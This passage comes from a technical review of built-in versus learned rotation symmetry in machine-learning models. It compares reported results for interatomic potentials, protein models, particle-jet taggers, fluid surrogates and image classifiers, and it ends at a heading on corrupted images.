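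AlphaFold 3 was still the reference point in 2026. *Protein Structure Prediction* (He, Luo et al., 2026) describes the field as moving from single proteins to mixed molecular systems, and from prediction to design. *DCFold* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) identifies AlphaFold 3's many denoising steps as a bottleneck and presents a model that generates a structure in one step, with similar accuracy and 15 times faster inference. The speed-up comes from a new training method for diffusion models and has no direct bearing on symmetry.

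Some protein generation models still use equivariance. RFdiffusion, an influential design model from 2023, builds on a network with equivariant layers. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* also describes RedNet, which uses equivariant attention to design proteins. The paper adds that equivariant networks are an elegant way to capture many-body effects, which depend on several atoms at once and may be essential for some problems in protein dynamics.

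### Potentials with built-in rotation symmetry

The first argument for equivariant interatomic potentials was data efficiency. In 2022, Simon Batzner and colleagues reported that their network, NequIP, beat earlier models with up to a thousand times less training data. Trikha and colleagues still cite the work as showing that equivariant features greatly reduce the data required.

NequIP's developers also compared a version of the network whose features included vectors with one whose features were only single numbers. Error fell faster with more data in the version with vectors. Both versions are exactly symmetric under rotation, so the faster improvement came from the extra geometric detail, as it did in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's scaling experiments.

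The early datasets often held only hundreds or thousands of structures. OMat24 has 118 million, so data efficiency matters less. The table gives errors on OMat24's validation set, with figures from Liao and colleagues and *DPA4* (2026). Every model in the table is equivariant. A model either predicts forces directly, as a separate output, or calculates them as the gradient of the energy it predicts.

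| Model | Parameters | Forces | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 30 million | Gradient | 10.7 | 47.3 | – |
| UMA-M | 1.4 billion (50 million active) | Gradient | 10.0 | 47.3 | 129,024 |
| UMA-L | 700 million | Direct | 9.7 | 43.5 | 95,232 |
| EquiformerV3, degree 4 | 30 million | Gradient | 10.4 | 43.5 | 4,782 |
| EquiformerV3, degree 6 | 49 million | Gradient | 10.1 | 41.6 | 9,197 |
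| DPA4-Pro | 25 million | Gradient | 9.4 | 42.7 | 1,474 |

EquiformerV3 matches UMA-L's force error with 1/23 of the parameters, though its energy error is higher. Their efficiency can't be compared directly, because UMA was also trained on other kinds of chemistry and its GPU-hours include that training. The comparison also doesn't support equivariance over learned symmetry, since both models are equivariant. It does show that parameter count is a poor guide to the accuracy of these models.

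*DPA4* weakens the hardware objection. Its developers restructured the training code so that a compiler could process the energy and forces together. This change, combined with 16-bit arithmetic for some operations, made training 3.1 times faster. When training was limited to the same 1.58 million structures, DPA4-Plus scored 0.829 on a materials benchmark, against 0.830 for EquiformerV3, and processed 11.9 times as many atoms per second. Particular designs and their software therefore caused some of the slowness of equivariant networks.

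*E2Former-V3* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by treating atoms unequally. Its standard version updates hydrogen atoms in two of the network's four blocks and all other atoms in all four. Simulations of biological molecules contain many hydrogen atoms because they contain a lot of water. In one of the paper's examples, 10,334 of the 15,961 atoms are hydrogen. On OMol25, the standard version had a force error of 8.15 meV/Å, compared with 8.38 for E2Former-V2, and ran about 1.8 times as fast. A more aggressive version ran four to five times as fast on systems in water, but its error rose to 11.27.

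The standard version was better on electrolytes and organic molecules but worse on biomolecules and metals, and its energy error was higher than E2Former-V2's. In simulations, both versions made water about 7.5% too dense, which shows that a low average force error doesn't guarantee correct physical properties.

### Potentials that learn rotation symmetry

The main rivals to equivariant models relax rotation symmetry but usually keep other constraints. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate which symmetries a network can learn from data augmentation. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å, and count the transformed copies needed to cover a symmetry at that resolution.

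| Symmetry | Estimated copies per structure |
|---|---|
| Translations within a cell 10 Å wide | 1,000,000 |
| Reorderings of 30 neighbours | 30!, about 3 × 10³² |
| Rotations | 20,000 |
| Inversion through a point | 2 |

The figure for rotations is the number of squares 0.1 Å wide that would cover a sphere with a radius of 4 Å. It counts only the directions in which one distant atom can lie. The structure can also spin about that direction, which raises the count by up to 250 times, to about five million. But networks interpolate, and large datasets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so neither figure is a real requirement. The estimate still helps explain why model builders who give up rotation symmetry almost always keep permutation and translation symmetry.

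Bigi and colleagues' network, PET, passes messages between neighbouring atoms and runs a standard transformer within each atom's neighbourhood, with one token per neighbour. EScAIP also applies attention within neighbourhoods and doesn't strictly enforce rotation symmetry. On SPICE, a dataset of small organic molecules, the best result has alternated between models that strictly enforce rotation symmetry and models that don't. The errors below are geometric means over the seven parts of the test set. Those for EScAIP and PET are calculated from the separate scores that Bigi and colleagues report.

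| Model | First released | Rotation symmetry | Mean force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 2023 | Built in | 11.66 |
| EScAIP | 2024 | Learned | 5.87 |
| eSEN | 2025 | Built in | 2.58 |
| PET | January 2026 | Learned | 2.21 |
| DPA4-Plus | June 2026 | Built in | 1.64 |

Each row would have supported a different conclusion about equivariance when its results came out. The steady fall in error suggests that general progress in design and training mattered more than the choice between built-in and learned symmetry. The models also differ in size, with PET at 190 million parameters here, eSEN at 6.5 million and DPA4-Plus at 8.8 million. Bigi and colleagues trained PET for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, but they infer from the models' running speeds that total compute was about the same.

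Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed the neighbourhoods as well. They used the architecture of LLaMA 2, a language model, with atomic coordinates, charge and spin as input. The network first learned to predict rounded coordinates, energies and forces one token at a time, as a language model predicts words. It then learned to output unrounded energies and forces. Both stages used random rotations.

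The researchers trained a version with about a billion parameters on four million OMol25 molecules and compared it with a small eSEN trained on the same data with similar nominal FLOPs.

| | Plain transformer | eSEN, direct forces |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | 42,000 | 32,000 |
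| Time for a 100-atom system (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer predicted energies 9% better than eSEN but forces 41% worse. Molecular simulation runs on forces, so eSEN is the more accurate model for that purpose. The transformer came fairly close to eSEN's accuracy without using a list of neighbouring atoms, and it ran faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters. It also learned to concentrate on nearby atoms. In the early layers, attention fell off roughly with the square of the distance, mostly within the 6–12 Å range that designers of other potentials choose by hand.

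Kreiman and colleagues tested rotation symmetry by comparing the forces on a rotated molecule with the rotated original forces. The average cosine similarity exceeded 0.99, but a cosine of 0.99 still corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The comparison with eSEN also leaves out the most accurate current models. On a similar test, DPA4-Pro's force error is about 5 meV/Å, after training on about 100 million calculations. No one has published a plain transformer trained on that much molecular data with comparable results, so it is unclear how much of DPA4-Pro's advantage comes from the data.

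### The Matbench Discovery ranking

Matbench Discovery is a public leaderboard for materials models. Its combined score gives 50% of the weight to identifying stable crystals (an F1 score), 40% to predicting how well crystals conduct heat, and 10% to finding the correct atomic positions. These are the results for selected models on 25 November 2026:

| Rank | Model | Rotation symmetry | Forces | Parameters (millions) | F1 | Heat conduction error | Score |
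|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max | Built in | Gradient | 99 | 0.935 | 0.081 | 0.913 |
| 6 | EquiformerV3 | Built in | Gradient | 30 | 0.931 | 0.118 | 0.902 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | Learned | Gradient | 730 | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.898 |
| 9 | DPA-4.1-Air | Built in | Gradient | 5 | 0.921 | 0.136 | 0.893 |
| 11 | eSEN | Built in | Gradient | 30 | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.888 |
| 19 | Orb v3 | Learned | Gradient | 26 | 0.905 | 0.210 | 0.861 |
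| 42 | EquiformerV2 | Built in | Direct | 87 | 0.917 | 1.771 | 0.558 |
| 43 | Orb v2 | Learned | Direct | 25 | 0.880 | 1.734 | 0.528 |

DPA-4.1-Max, an equivariant model, now leads, but EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced that PET held first place in February. Two months later, EquiformerV3 became the first model to score above 0.9. PET is now 0.015 points behind DPA-4.1-Max, which also trained on extra data about crystal vibrations. A version of DPA-4.1-Max trained without that data scores 0.910.

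PET is far more efficient than one would expect from its 730 million parameters. Most potentials spend most of their computation on pairs of atoms, and a structure typically has 30 to 50 times as many neighbouring pairs as atoms. Bigi and colleagues put many of the extra parameters into the features of single atoms, where they add almost nothing to the running time.

PET was slower to train, however. According to Liao and colleagues, it took 20,500 GPU-hours and 15 passes over OMat24, while EquiformerV3 took 5,700 GPU-hours and six passes. Bigi and colleagues also found that their network needed more passes than equivariant ones, and think this is because it has to learn the symmetry. Their leaderboard result doesn't rely only on learned symmetry, because they averaged the predictions over a grid of rotations. The averaging mainly improved the relaxed atomic positions.

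### Conserving energy is a separate constraint

In the table above, how a model calculates forces affects the heat conduction error far more than rotation symmetry does. EquiformerV2 and Orb v2 both predict forces directly and have errors above 1.7, although only EquiformerV2 builds in the symmetry. EquiformerV3 and PET, which calculate forces as gradients of the energy, have almost the same low error. The newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, but rotation symmetry does not easily explain the pattern.

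Symmetry and energy conservation are independent properties. If an atom at position (x, y) in a plane feels the force (−y, x), rotating the position rotates the force by the same angle, so the force is exactly equivariant. But it does not conserve energy, because it always pushes the atom around the circle and adds 2π units of energy on each trip around a circle of radius 1. Conversely, the energy x² + 2y² gives the force (−2x, −4y), which conserves energy but is not rotationally symmetric.

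Heat conduction also depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy, so the energy must be smooth. Attention can break this smoothness at the cutoff, the distance beyond which a potential ignores other atoms. Suppose an atom has one neighbour, which receives all its attention. If a second atom with the same score moves inside the cutoff, the first neighbour's weight suddenly drops from 1 to 1/2. Liao and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each term in the softmax by a factor that falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff. If the first neighbour's factor is 1 and the second atom's is u, the first neighbour's weight is 1/(1 + u), which declines gradually as the second atom approaches. PET, which has no equivariant features, also scales its attention weights to keep them smooth.

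One argument for equivariant potentials, suggested by Joshi, is that equivariant features help a network learn smooth, realistic energies. Tim Duignan of Orbital Materials, which develops Orb, replied that equivariance and smoothness are not necessarily linked. Joshi conceded that he might be wrong and expected the next version of Orb to test the idea. Orb v3 and then PET have since learned usefully smooth energies without built-in rotation symmetry.

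Predicting forces directly, instead of computing them from the energy gradient, makes a model two to three times as fast, so several teams pretrain with direct forces and then fine-tune with gradient forces. After this fine-tuning, the plain transformer also conserved energy in short simulations of five molecules, but its training became less stable.

### Why generators can tolerate inexact symmetry

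Generative models and interatomic potentials use rotation symmetry differently. Joshi points out that if a diffusion model produces different molecules from two rotated copies of the same noise, both can still be valid. Randomly rotating each finished molecule also removes any preference for certain orientations and makes the distribution of outputs exactly invariant, with almost no extra computation. A potential has to predict the right energy for a particular structure, and averaging its predictions over rotations is much slower.

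Small errors in symmetry can also change a result qualitatively. Bigi and colleagues describe titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic crystal, an arrangement that is unstable at low temperature. By symmetry, the forces on the atoms are exactly zero, so the atoms stay in place when an equivariant model is used to search for a nearby low-energy structure. PET's slight asymmetries pushed the crystal into a different, more stable arrangement. This may help someone looking for stable materials, but not someone studying the original crystal.

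They then relaxed 256,963 crystal structures with PET and used standard software to check whether each kept its original symmetry. With gradient forces and the default tolerance of 0.01 Å, 70% kept it. With direct forces, only 16% did, but averaging over rotations and reflections raised this to 77%. At a looser tolerance of 0.1 Å, the figures were 88% for gradient forces and 81% for direct forces without averaging. Most of the distortions were therefore tiny, though large enough to make automatic software misidentify the symmetry.

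A small bias towards one direction could accumulate over a long simulation, because one nanosecond at half a femtosecond per step takes two million force calculations. Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the whole system at random before each step. This turns the bias into noise that averages out, and it adds very little computation.

The computation required for augmentation explains the split between generators and potentials better than the amount of data does. AlphaFold 3 could reuse one pass through its trunk for 48 rotated copies, whereas a potential has to process every rotated structure from the beginning. Joshi associates learned symmetry with large datasets and built-in symmetry with limited data. But experimenters have determined only a few hundred thousand protein structures, while OMat24 and OMol25 each contain about 100 million calculations. If the amount of data explained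 the split, developers of potentials should have been the first to abandon equivariance.

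## When the data break the symmetry

The energy of an isolated molecule is exactly symmetric under rotation. In many other tasks, the symmetry holds only partly because gravity, a measuring instrument or the data collection method favours certain directions.

Sometimes the task breaks the symmetry. Tilting a room by 90 degrees doesn't tilt the path of a falling ball, because gravity still pulls downwards. Only the symmetry under rotations about a vertical axis survives. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) obey Lorentz symmetry, but the beams single out a direction, which leaves only rotations around the beam and boosts along it. The structure of the detector then removes effectively all remaining continuous symmetry.

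In other cases, the correct answer obeys the symmetry but the examples favour some orientations, as photographs do. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measured this preference by training a small classifier to tell a dataset's original examples from randomly rotated copies. An accuracy of 50% means the data have no preferred orientation. If every image is upright and the rotations are quarter turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the rotated copies (an eighth of all the examples) end up upright again. On handwritten digits, the classifier reached 86.9%.

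They also measured whether orientation helps to predict the label. A network predicted each example's label from only a description of the example's orientation. They divided its error on randomly rotated data by its error on the original data, or inverted the ratio if they measured accuracy. A ratio near 1 means that orientation carries almost no information about the label.

### Letting a network break the symmetry

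A designer can give the network the special direction as an extra input. Suppose z is a reference vector, such as the direction of gravity, and the network is equivariant when x and z transform together:

f(g·x, g·z) = g·f(x, z)

In use, z stays fixed. If a transformation g leaves z unchanged, then f(g·x, z) = f(g·x, g·z) = g·f(x, z). The network therefore keeps every symmetry that leaves z unchanged and can break the others. For example, if z points up, the network can compute a point's height, x·z, which stays the same under rotations about the vertical axis but can change under other rotations. Training can also lead the network to ignore z. L-GATr uses reference vectors in this way to learn how the beam and detector break the Lorentz symmetry.

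Other methods loosen the constraint on the layers. The hybrid Quick ViT leaves its later layers unconstrained. The 2022 paper *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* is an early example of relaxing the constraint instead of removing it. On the four-pixel ring, a relaxed layer might multiply one pixel by 2.1 and the others by 2, and training would penalize such differences.

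A model can also take in a direction-dependent number as if rotation didn't change it. *Velocityformer* (Tröster, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict the velocities of galaxies from their positions. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion also affects the redshift, which distorts the map along the line of sight. Velocityformer, an adaptation of EquiformerV2, receives the coordinate along the line of sight as a degree-0 feature. The table gives mean squared errors for the best size of each model.

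| Model | Trained on 4 simulations | Trained on 38 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.651 | 0.614 |
| Full rotation symmetry | 0.652 | 0.600 |
| Symmetry broken along the line of sight | 0.627 | 0.596 |

Matching the broken symmetry reduced the error by 4% with four simulations, but by less than 1% with 38, which is within the reported uncertainty. A slightly wrong constraint therefore did less harm as data grew, unlike in the regression example, where it did more. This may be because the distortion leaves a pattern in the galaxies' positions from which a fully equivariant network can learn to infer the line of sight. Both equivariant versions took much longer per example than the standard transformer.

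### Particle jets

Collisions at the LHC produce jets, narrow sprays of particles. A jet tagger is a classifier that identifies which kind of particle started a jet. Favaro and colleagues trained taggers on three simulated datasets, each with about 100 million jets.

| Dataset | Task | Detector simulation | Inputs besides energy and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop | Separate top-quark jets from ordinary ones | Full ATLAS detector | None |
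| JetClass | Distinguish ten kinds of jet | Fast, simplified | Particle types and track displacements |
| JetSet | Flavour tagging, such as finding bottom and charm quarks | Full ATLAS detector | 19 numbers, mostly about tracks |

They compared a standard transformer with L-GATr, its slimmer variant L-GATr-slim, the LLoCa transformer, and the Particle Transformer (ParT), which has no constrained layers. ParT computes a few quantities for each pair of particles, such as their combined mass, and adds a learned function of them to the attention scores. These quantities don't change under rotations around the beam or boosts along it.

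The models came in five sizes, from about 40,000 to 48 million parameters, although L-GATr took too long to train at the largest size. Each model trained for a million steps of 512 jets, or about five passes through the data. The researchers then fitted the law

loss = L∞ + B/N^β

where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that ever larger models would approach with the same data.

| Model | L∞, ATLASTop | L∞, JetClass | L∞, JetSet | β, ATLASTop | β, JetClass | β, JetSet |
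|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.2335 | 0.4030 | 0.4207 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ParT | 0.2222 | 0.3716 | – | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| LLoCa transformer | 0.2251 | 0.3754 | 0.4208 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| L-GATr | 0.2210 | 0.3710 | 0.4207 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| L-GATr-slim | 0.2196 | 0.3706 | 0.4198 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

L-GATr-slim's limiting loss is 6% lower than the standard transformer's on ATLASTop and 8% lower on JetClass, but only 0.2% lower on JetSet. These limits are extrapolated from a three-parameter curve fitted to at most five sizes. However, the equivariant models were also clearly ahead within the tested range on ATLASTop and JetClass.

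On JetClass, the standard transformer has the largest exponent because its loss quickly levels off at a worse value. The law includes this limiting loss, so a larger exponent is not an advantage in itself. Favaro and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data, so more jets might lower that limit.

ParT's results suggest that most of the gain doesn't require constrained layers. ParT closes 81% of the gap in limiting loss between the standard transformer and L-GATr-slim on ATLASTop, and 97% on JetClass. But calculating features for every pair of particles takes time. In a comparison on JetClass, ParT trained in 19 hours and reached 86.1% accuracy, L-GATr-slim took 16 hours and reached 86.6%, and the standard transformer took 9 hours and reached 85.5%.

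The lack of a gain in flavour tagging comes from the inputs. Particles that contain a bottom quark travel a short distance before they decay, so some tracks start away from the collision point. The networks all receive these displacements as plain numbers and can use them equally well. Similarly, in JetClass, Lorentz symmetry helps a lot with top quarks and W and Z bosons that decay into quarks, where the masses of groups of particles matter. It hardly helps with Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks, because the displaced tracks already identify them.

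A displacement is a geometric quantity, but Favaro and colleagues treated it as a plain number because its format did not suit the networks' four-vectors. An equivariant network that encoded displacements better might gain more from flavour data than these models did.

### Which jet tagger is best at a given cost

Much of the LHC's computing runs on CPUs, so Favaro and colleagues timed the taggers on single jets of 50 particles. On ATLASTop and JetClass, the standard transformer had the lowest loss for time limits up to about one millisecond per jet, and L-GATr-slim was best above that. The LLoCa transformer overtook the standard one at about 5 milliseconds. On JetSet, the standard transformer was best up to about 10 milliseconds. The full L-GATr was slower than L-GATr-slim for similar accuracy.

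The standard transformer's advantage on small budgets comes more from optimised software than from needing fewer operations. Measured in FLOPs, the symmetry-aware models were far ahead on ATLASTop and JetClass even at low budgets. The results for memory were similar to those for CPU time. L-GATr-slim and the standard transformer performed about equally at 0.1 gigabytes, and L-GATr-slim did much better with more memory.

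Unlike the standard transformer, the equivariant models need 32-bit numbers to stay accurate. An earlier study of the same architectures found only a small loss of accuracy at 16 bits, but it used far less training data.

Boosts can also destabilize training at full precision. A boost with factor γ multiplies the typical magnitude of a random four-vector by γ, and the LLoCa transformer applies such transformations in every layer. At the largest model size, training was unstable until the researchers divided each transformation by γ.

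A much larger model with more data can make up for the lack of built-in symmetry. Favaro and colleagues pre-trained the largest L-GATr-slim on JetClass, then fine-tuned it on a smaller top-quark dataset. They compared it with OmniLearned-L, which has no built-in Lorentz symmetry but has nine times as many parameters and was trained on ten times as many jets. At a threshold that keeps half of the top jets, L-GATr-slim let through one background jet in 693 and OmniLearned-L one in 688. At a stricter threshold that keeps 30%, OmniLearned-L did better, with one in 3,486 against L-GATr-slim's one in 3,062.

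### Air around cars and blood in arteries

Whether a fluid problem is symmetric depends on its boundary conditions as well as its equations. If a car in a wind tunnel is turned but the wind is not, the flow around the car changes instead of just turning with it. *Symmetry in the Wild* (Rygiel, Suk and colleagues, 2026) compares AB-UPT, a non-equivariant transformer for large fluid simulations, with AB-GATr, a version of AB-UPT based on geometric algebra. The errors below are percentages for test data in their original orientation.

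| Data and predicted quantity | Alignment | AB-UPT | AB-UPT with random rotations | AB-GATr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, pressure | All cars aligned | 5.30 | 6.23 | 6.31 |
| Cars, velocity | All cars aligned | 1.31 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| Synthetic coronary arteries, velocity | Inlets aligned | 2.02 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Brain aneurysms, velocity | None | 25.5 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
| Aortic aneurysms, velocity | Inlets aligned | 57.5 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

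Building in the symmetry raised the velocity error on cars by two thirds. Every car faces the same way and the wind always comes from the same direction, so AB-UPT can learn that direction as a fixed property of the coordinates, while AB-GATr has to infer it from the shape of the car. Augmentation removes the same cue. Training AB-UPT with rotations of up to 5 degrees raised its velocity error on aligned cars from 1.31% to 1.58%, and rotations of up to 30 degrees raised it to 1.81%. But relying on the cue makes a model fragile. Without augmentation, test rotations of up to 5 degrees increased AB-UPT's error to 10.5%.

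AB-GATr did best of the three on arteries, even on brain aneurysms, where the 8,495 training examples were a lot for this field. In Lawrence and colleagues' test, a classifier distinguished original cars from transformed ones 99% of the time, but did so for brain aneurysms only 61% of the time. The cars' orientation was also informative, with a ratio of 2.54.

The inputs may explain part of the contrast. The models received only coordinates for cars, but for arteries they also received distances to the inlet and outlets, which indicate where the blood enters. Giving AB-GATr the wind direction as a reference vector might reduce its disadvantage on cars, but Rygiel and colleagues did not test this.

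According to the abstract of the AB-GATr paper, AB-GATr reliably outperforms data augmentation on all the benchmarks, but augmentation was slightly better at predicting pressure on cars. AB-GATr had fewer parameters than AB-UPT (1.6 million versus 7 million) but took about twice as long to train on the coronary arteries (70 hours versus 34). Geometric algebra may also suit these problems for reasons other than symmetry.

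### Turbulence on a grid

Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow takes too much computing, so engineers simulate the large ones and use a subgrid closure to estimate the effect of the rest. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* tests symmetry in such closures on channel flow. The flow equations are symmetric under all rotations, but only 24 rotations map a cubic grid onto itself. The researchers therefore treated those 24 as the relevant symmetry and trained the non-equivariant networks on data rotated by the same 24 rotations.

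The table gives the correlation between predicted and true stress in parts of the flow not used for training. "Single point" networks take the flow at one grid point as input. "Neighbourhood" networks are convolutional and also use nearby points. The Clark formula is a standard closure from 1979 that needs no training.

| Model | Parameters | Near the wall | Channel centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark formula | – | 0.491 | 0.633 |
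| Single point, augmented | 21,765 | 0.533 | 0.655 |
| Single point, equivariant | 21,445 | 0.517 | 0.647 |
| Neighbourhood, augmented | 95,429 | 0.700 | 0.814 |
| Neighbourhood, equivariant | 46,872 | 0.760 | 0.874 |

Built-in symmetry didn't improve the single-point networks, probably because one point doesn't contain enough information to predict the stress. Given a neighbourhood of points, the equivariant network gained 0.06 with half the parameters. The gain was the same in both regions, although turbulence near the wall is much more directional. A preferred direction in the data need not reduce the benefit of equivariance if the relationship between input and output still obeys the symmetry.

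However, the ordinary convolutional network had the lower loss above about 600,000 parameters, and also at equal running time. The researchers argue that practical closures must have fewer parameters than that because a simulation runs them at every grid point. They trained each configuration only once.

*Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) tests symmetry together with conservation laws, again in convolutional networks with matched parameter counts. Combining the two improved the fluid models.

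### Molecules, shapes and motion in one design

Comparisons between different architectures can't isolate the effect of symmetry, so Vadgama, Islam and colleagues built Rapidash, a convolutional design whose symmetries they can switch on and off (*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, 2025). They tested it on the dipole moments of QM9 molecules, on labelling the parts of aligned ShapeNet objects, and on predicting human motion from 200 training examples. Some versions also received a reference frame, a set of axes that shows which way the object faces.

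| Built-in symmetry | Dipole error (thousandths of a debye) | Shapes, aligned (% overlap) | Shapes, rotated (% overlap) | Motion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 22.1 | 85.2 | 31.6 | 5.56 |
| Translation and rotation | 10.4 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 5.43 |
| Translation and rotation, with a reference frame | – | 85.4 | 85.4 | 5.73 |

Building rotation symmetry into the network halved the error on molecules but slightly reduced accuracy on aligned shapes. Adding the reference frame restored the lost accuracy, and the network stayed accurate on rotated shapes because the frame rotated with them. Adding the frame works only if someone knows which way the object faces.

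In the table, the reference frame made motion prediction slightly worse, although Vadgama and colleagues say that reference frames consistently improve performance. When the network also received the body's velocities as vectors, the frame reduced the error slightly, from 4.77 to 4.69, which is within the uncertainty. Supplying the velocities as plain numbers, which breaks the symmetry, gave an error of 4.73 on the original data but 32.5 on rotated data.

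The rotation-equivariant version took about ten times as long per pass through the data as the translation-only version. Widening the translation-only version until it took equally long barely improved its accuracy on shapes, so the extra computation alone does not explain the results. All these networks are convolutional, and Vadgama and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

### When orientation carries information

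In these studies, built-in symmetry helped when the answer depended on geometric relationships among the inputs and the orientation of the data added little useful information. It gave almost no gain in flavour tagging, where plain numbers were most informative, and it hurt performance on cars, where the coordinate axes indicated the wind direction.

Alignment alone doesn't make equivariance harmful. Lawrence and colleagues could distinguish QM9's original molecules from rotated copies 98.3% of the time, apparently because the software that generated the structures aligned them. Yet on the original test molecules, an equivariant network predicted the size of the dipole moment with an error of 0.131 debye, compared with 0.275 for a transformer trained without augmentation. On ModelNet40, however, whose objects are also aligned, the equivariant network classified 60.1% correctly, compared with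 78.1% for the transformer.

The datasets differ in how much orientation reveals about the label. The ratio was 1.02 for the QM9 dipole and 1.41 for ModelNet40. The researchers also tested this directly on QM7b, a smaller set of molecules. With the original orientations, the equivariant network's error in predicting the dipole vector was less than half the unaugmented transformer's. When they rotated every molecule to point its dipole along the same axis, the transformer did better.

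This explains why equivariance does no harm on QM9, but not why it helps so much. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it helps because small fragments of molecules occur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. Their classifier recognised rotated fragments only 65.9% of the time. But small patches of ModelNet40 objects also have little preferred orientation, and equivariance still hurts there, so the orientation of fragments can be only part of the explanation.

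Full symmetry isn't always harmful when the data have an informative direction. On the galaxy data, the fully equivariant model did not receive the line of sight, but with 38 simulations it still had a lower error than the standard transformer.

*Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) adds a counterexample in which the data obey the symmetry exactly. Features come in blocks that a symmetric model has to keep or drop whole. Suppose one block has a single number, and omitting it adds 4 to the squared error. Another has three numbers, each of which adds 2 if omitted. A model with room for three numbers can keep the single number and two of the others, for an error of 2. A symmetric model of that size does best by keeping the block of three, for an error of 4. With room for all four numbers, both models have zero error. In the paper's experiments, trained attention heads were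 likewise symmetric only at sizes that fitted complete blocks. An equivariant transformer avoids this loss of accuracy if it is wide enough to hold every block the task needs.

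## Tests of robustness

A network with an exact symmetry is robust by construction to the transformations in that symmetry group, and experiments confirm this. There is less evidence that equivariance also helps with unfamiliar data, corrupted inputs or adversarial attacks, and in several experiments with attacks, invariance reduced robustness.

### Rotated photographs

Nordström and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on randomly rotated photographs without having trained them on any. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

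| Version | Loss, ViT-L | Loss, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Mirror hybrid | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Eight-symmetry hybrid | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Eight-symmetry invariant | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros follow from the design. That design guarantees nothing for a tilt of 30 degrees, so the test presumably used quarter turns. If the test drew evenly from all four orientations, including the original, the standard ViT-H lost about 17 points on the rotated photographs.

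The hybrid does no better than the standard network because only its first half, h, is equivariant. The second half, u, is unconstrained. For a photograph x rotated by g, the network computes u(h(g·x)) = u(g·h(x)). Since u was trained on upright photographs, it may respond to the transformed features g·h(x) in any way. In the invariant version, u receives the same features for g·x as for x, so its output is also the same.

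The hybrid still saves arithmetic because the saving comes from the block structure of individual layers, whereas the guarantee depends on the whole network.

Nordström and colleagues think the hybrids do slightly better on ordinary ImageNet because they can use the fact that photographs are upright. The hybrid ViT-H scores 0.3 points higher than the invariant version on ordinary ImageNet, but 13.4 points lower on rotated photographs. The invariant version would be more accurate overall if more than about 2% of the photographs came from the rotated set.

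The comparison omits a standard ViT trained on rotated photographs. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example of such training, using VGG16, a convolutional network. The network classified 92.9% of upright CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 34.0% after random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. Training on such rotations raised accuracy on rotated images to 83.8% but lowered accuracy on upright images to 85.0%.

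Approximate invariance is a weaker defence against rotations chosen by an attacker than against random ones. If a network misclassifies an image at one angle in a hundred, a random rotation will rarely reveal the error, but an attacker who tries all hundred angles will find it. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found rotation-equivariant convolutional networks significantly less vulnerable than ordinary ones to geometric attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

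### Unfamiliar data

Jegelka and Tahmasebi show two results alongside their claim about generalisation outside the training distribution, but both concern efficiency. One is NequIP's accuracy with little training data, and the other is the set of scaling curves from Brehmer and colleagues.

A model that fits familiar molecules better will often do better on unfamiliar ones too, whatever the reason for the better fit. A test is therefore evidence that symmetry adds robustness only if the equivariant model's lead grows on unfamiliar data, or if it does better there than a model with the same error on familiar data. The same standard applies to materials, scenes and robot tasks.

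In the regression with eight inputs and 20 samples, shifting the inputs' common component reduced the constrained learner's lead, while shifting the differences between the inputs increased it. The table gives each learner's excess risk.

| Test data | Unconstrained | Constrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.73 | 0.056 | 13 |
| Variance of the common component 100 times larger | 9.7 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
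| Variance of the differences between inputs 100 times larger | 64 | 0.056 | 1,147 |

The symmetry constraint removes any error in the differences between the weights, but not the error in their common value. How much it helps under a distribution shift therefore depends on which of these errors the shift magnifies. In a molecular model, the symmetry covers new orientations but not chemical elements missing from the training data.

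The clearest measurements described so far test shifts that the symmetry covers, such as the rotated ShapeNet objects of Vadgama and colleagues and the slightly turned cars of Rygiel and colleagues. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also tested this kind of shift and found that a plain transformer stayed approximately invariant under larger rotations than it had trained on. Most of the molecular comparisons used test data from the same collection as the training data, so they can't distinguish robustness from a better fit. They also don't show whether equivariant models do better on new chemistry than their lower error on familiar data would predict.

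### Corrupted images

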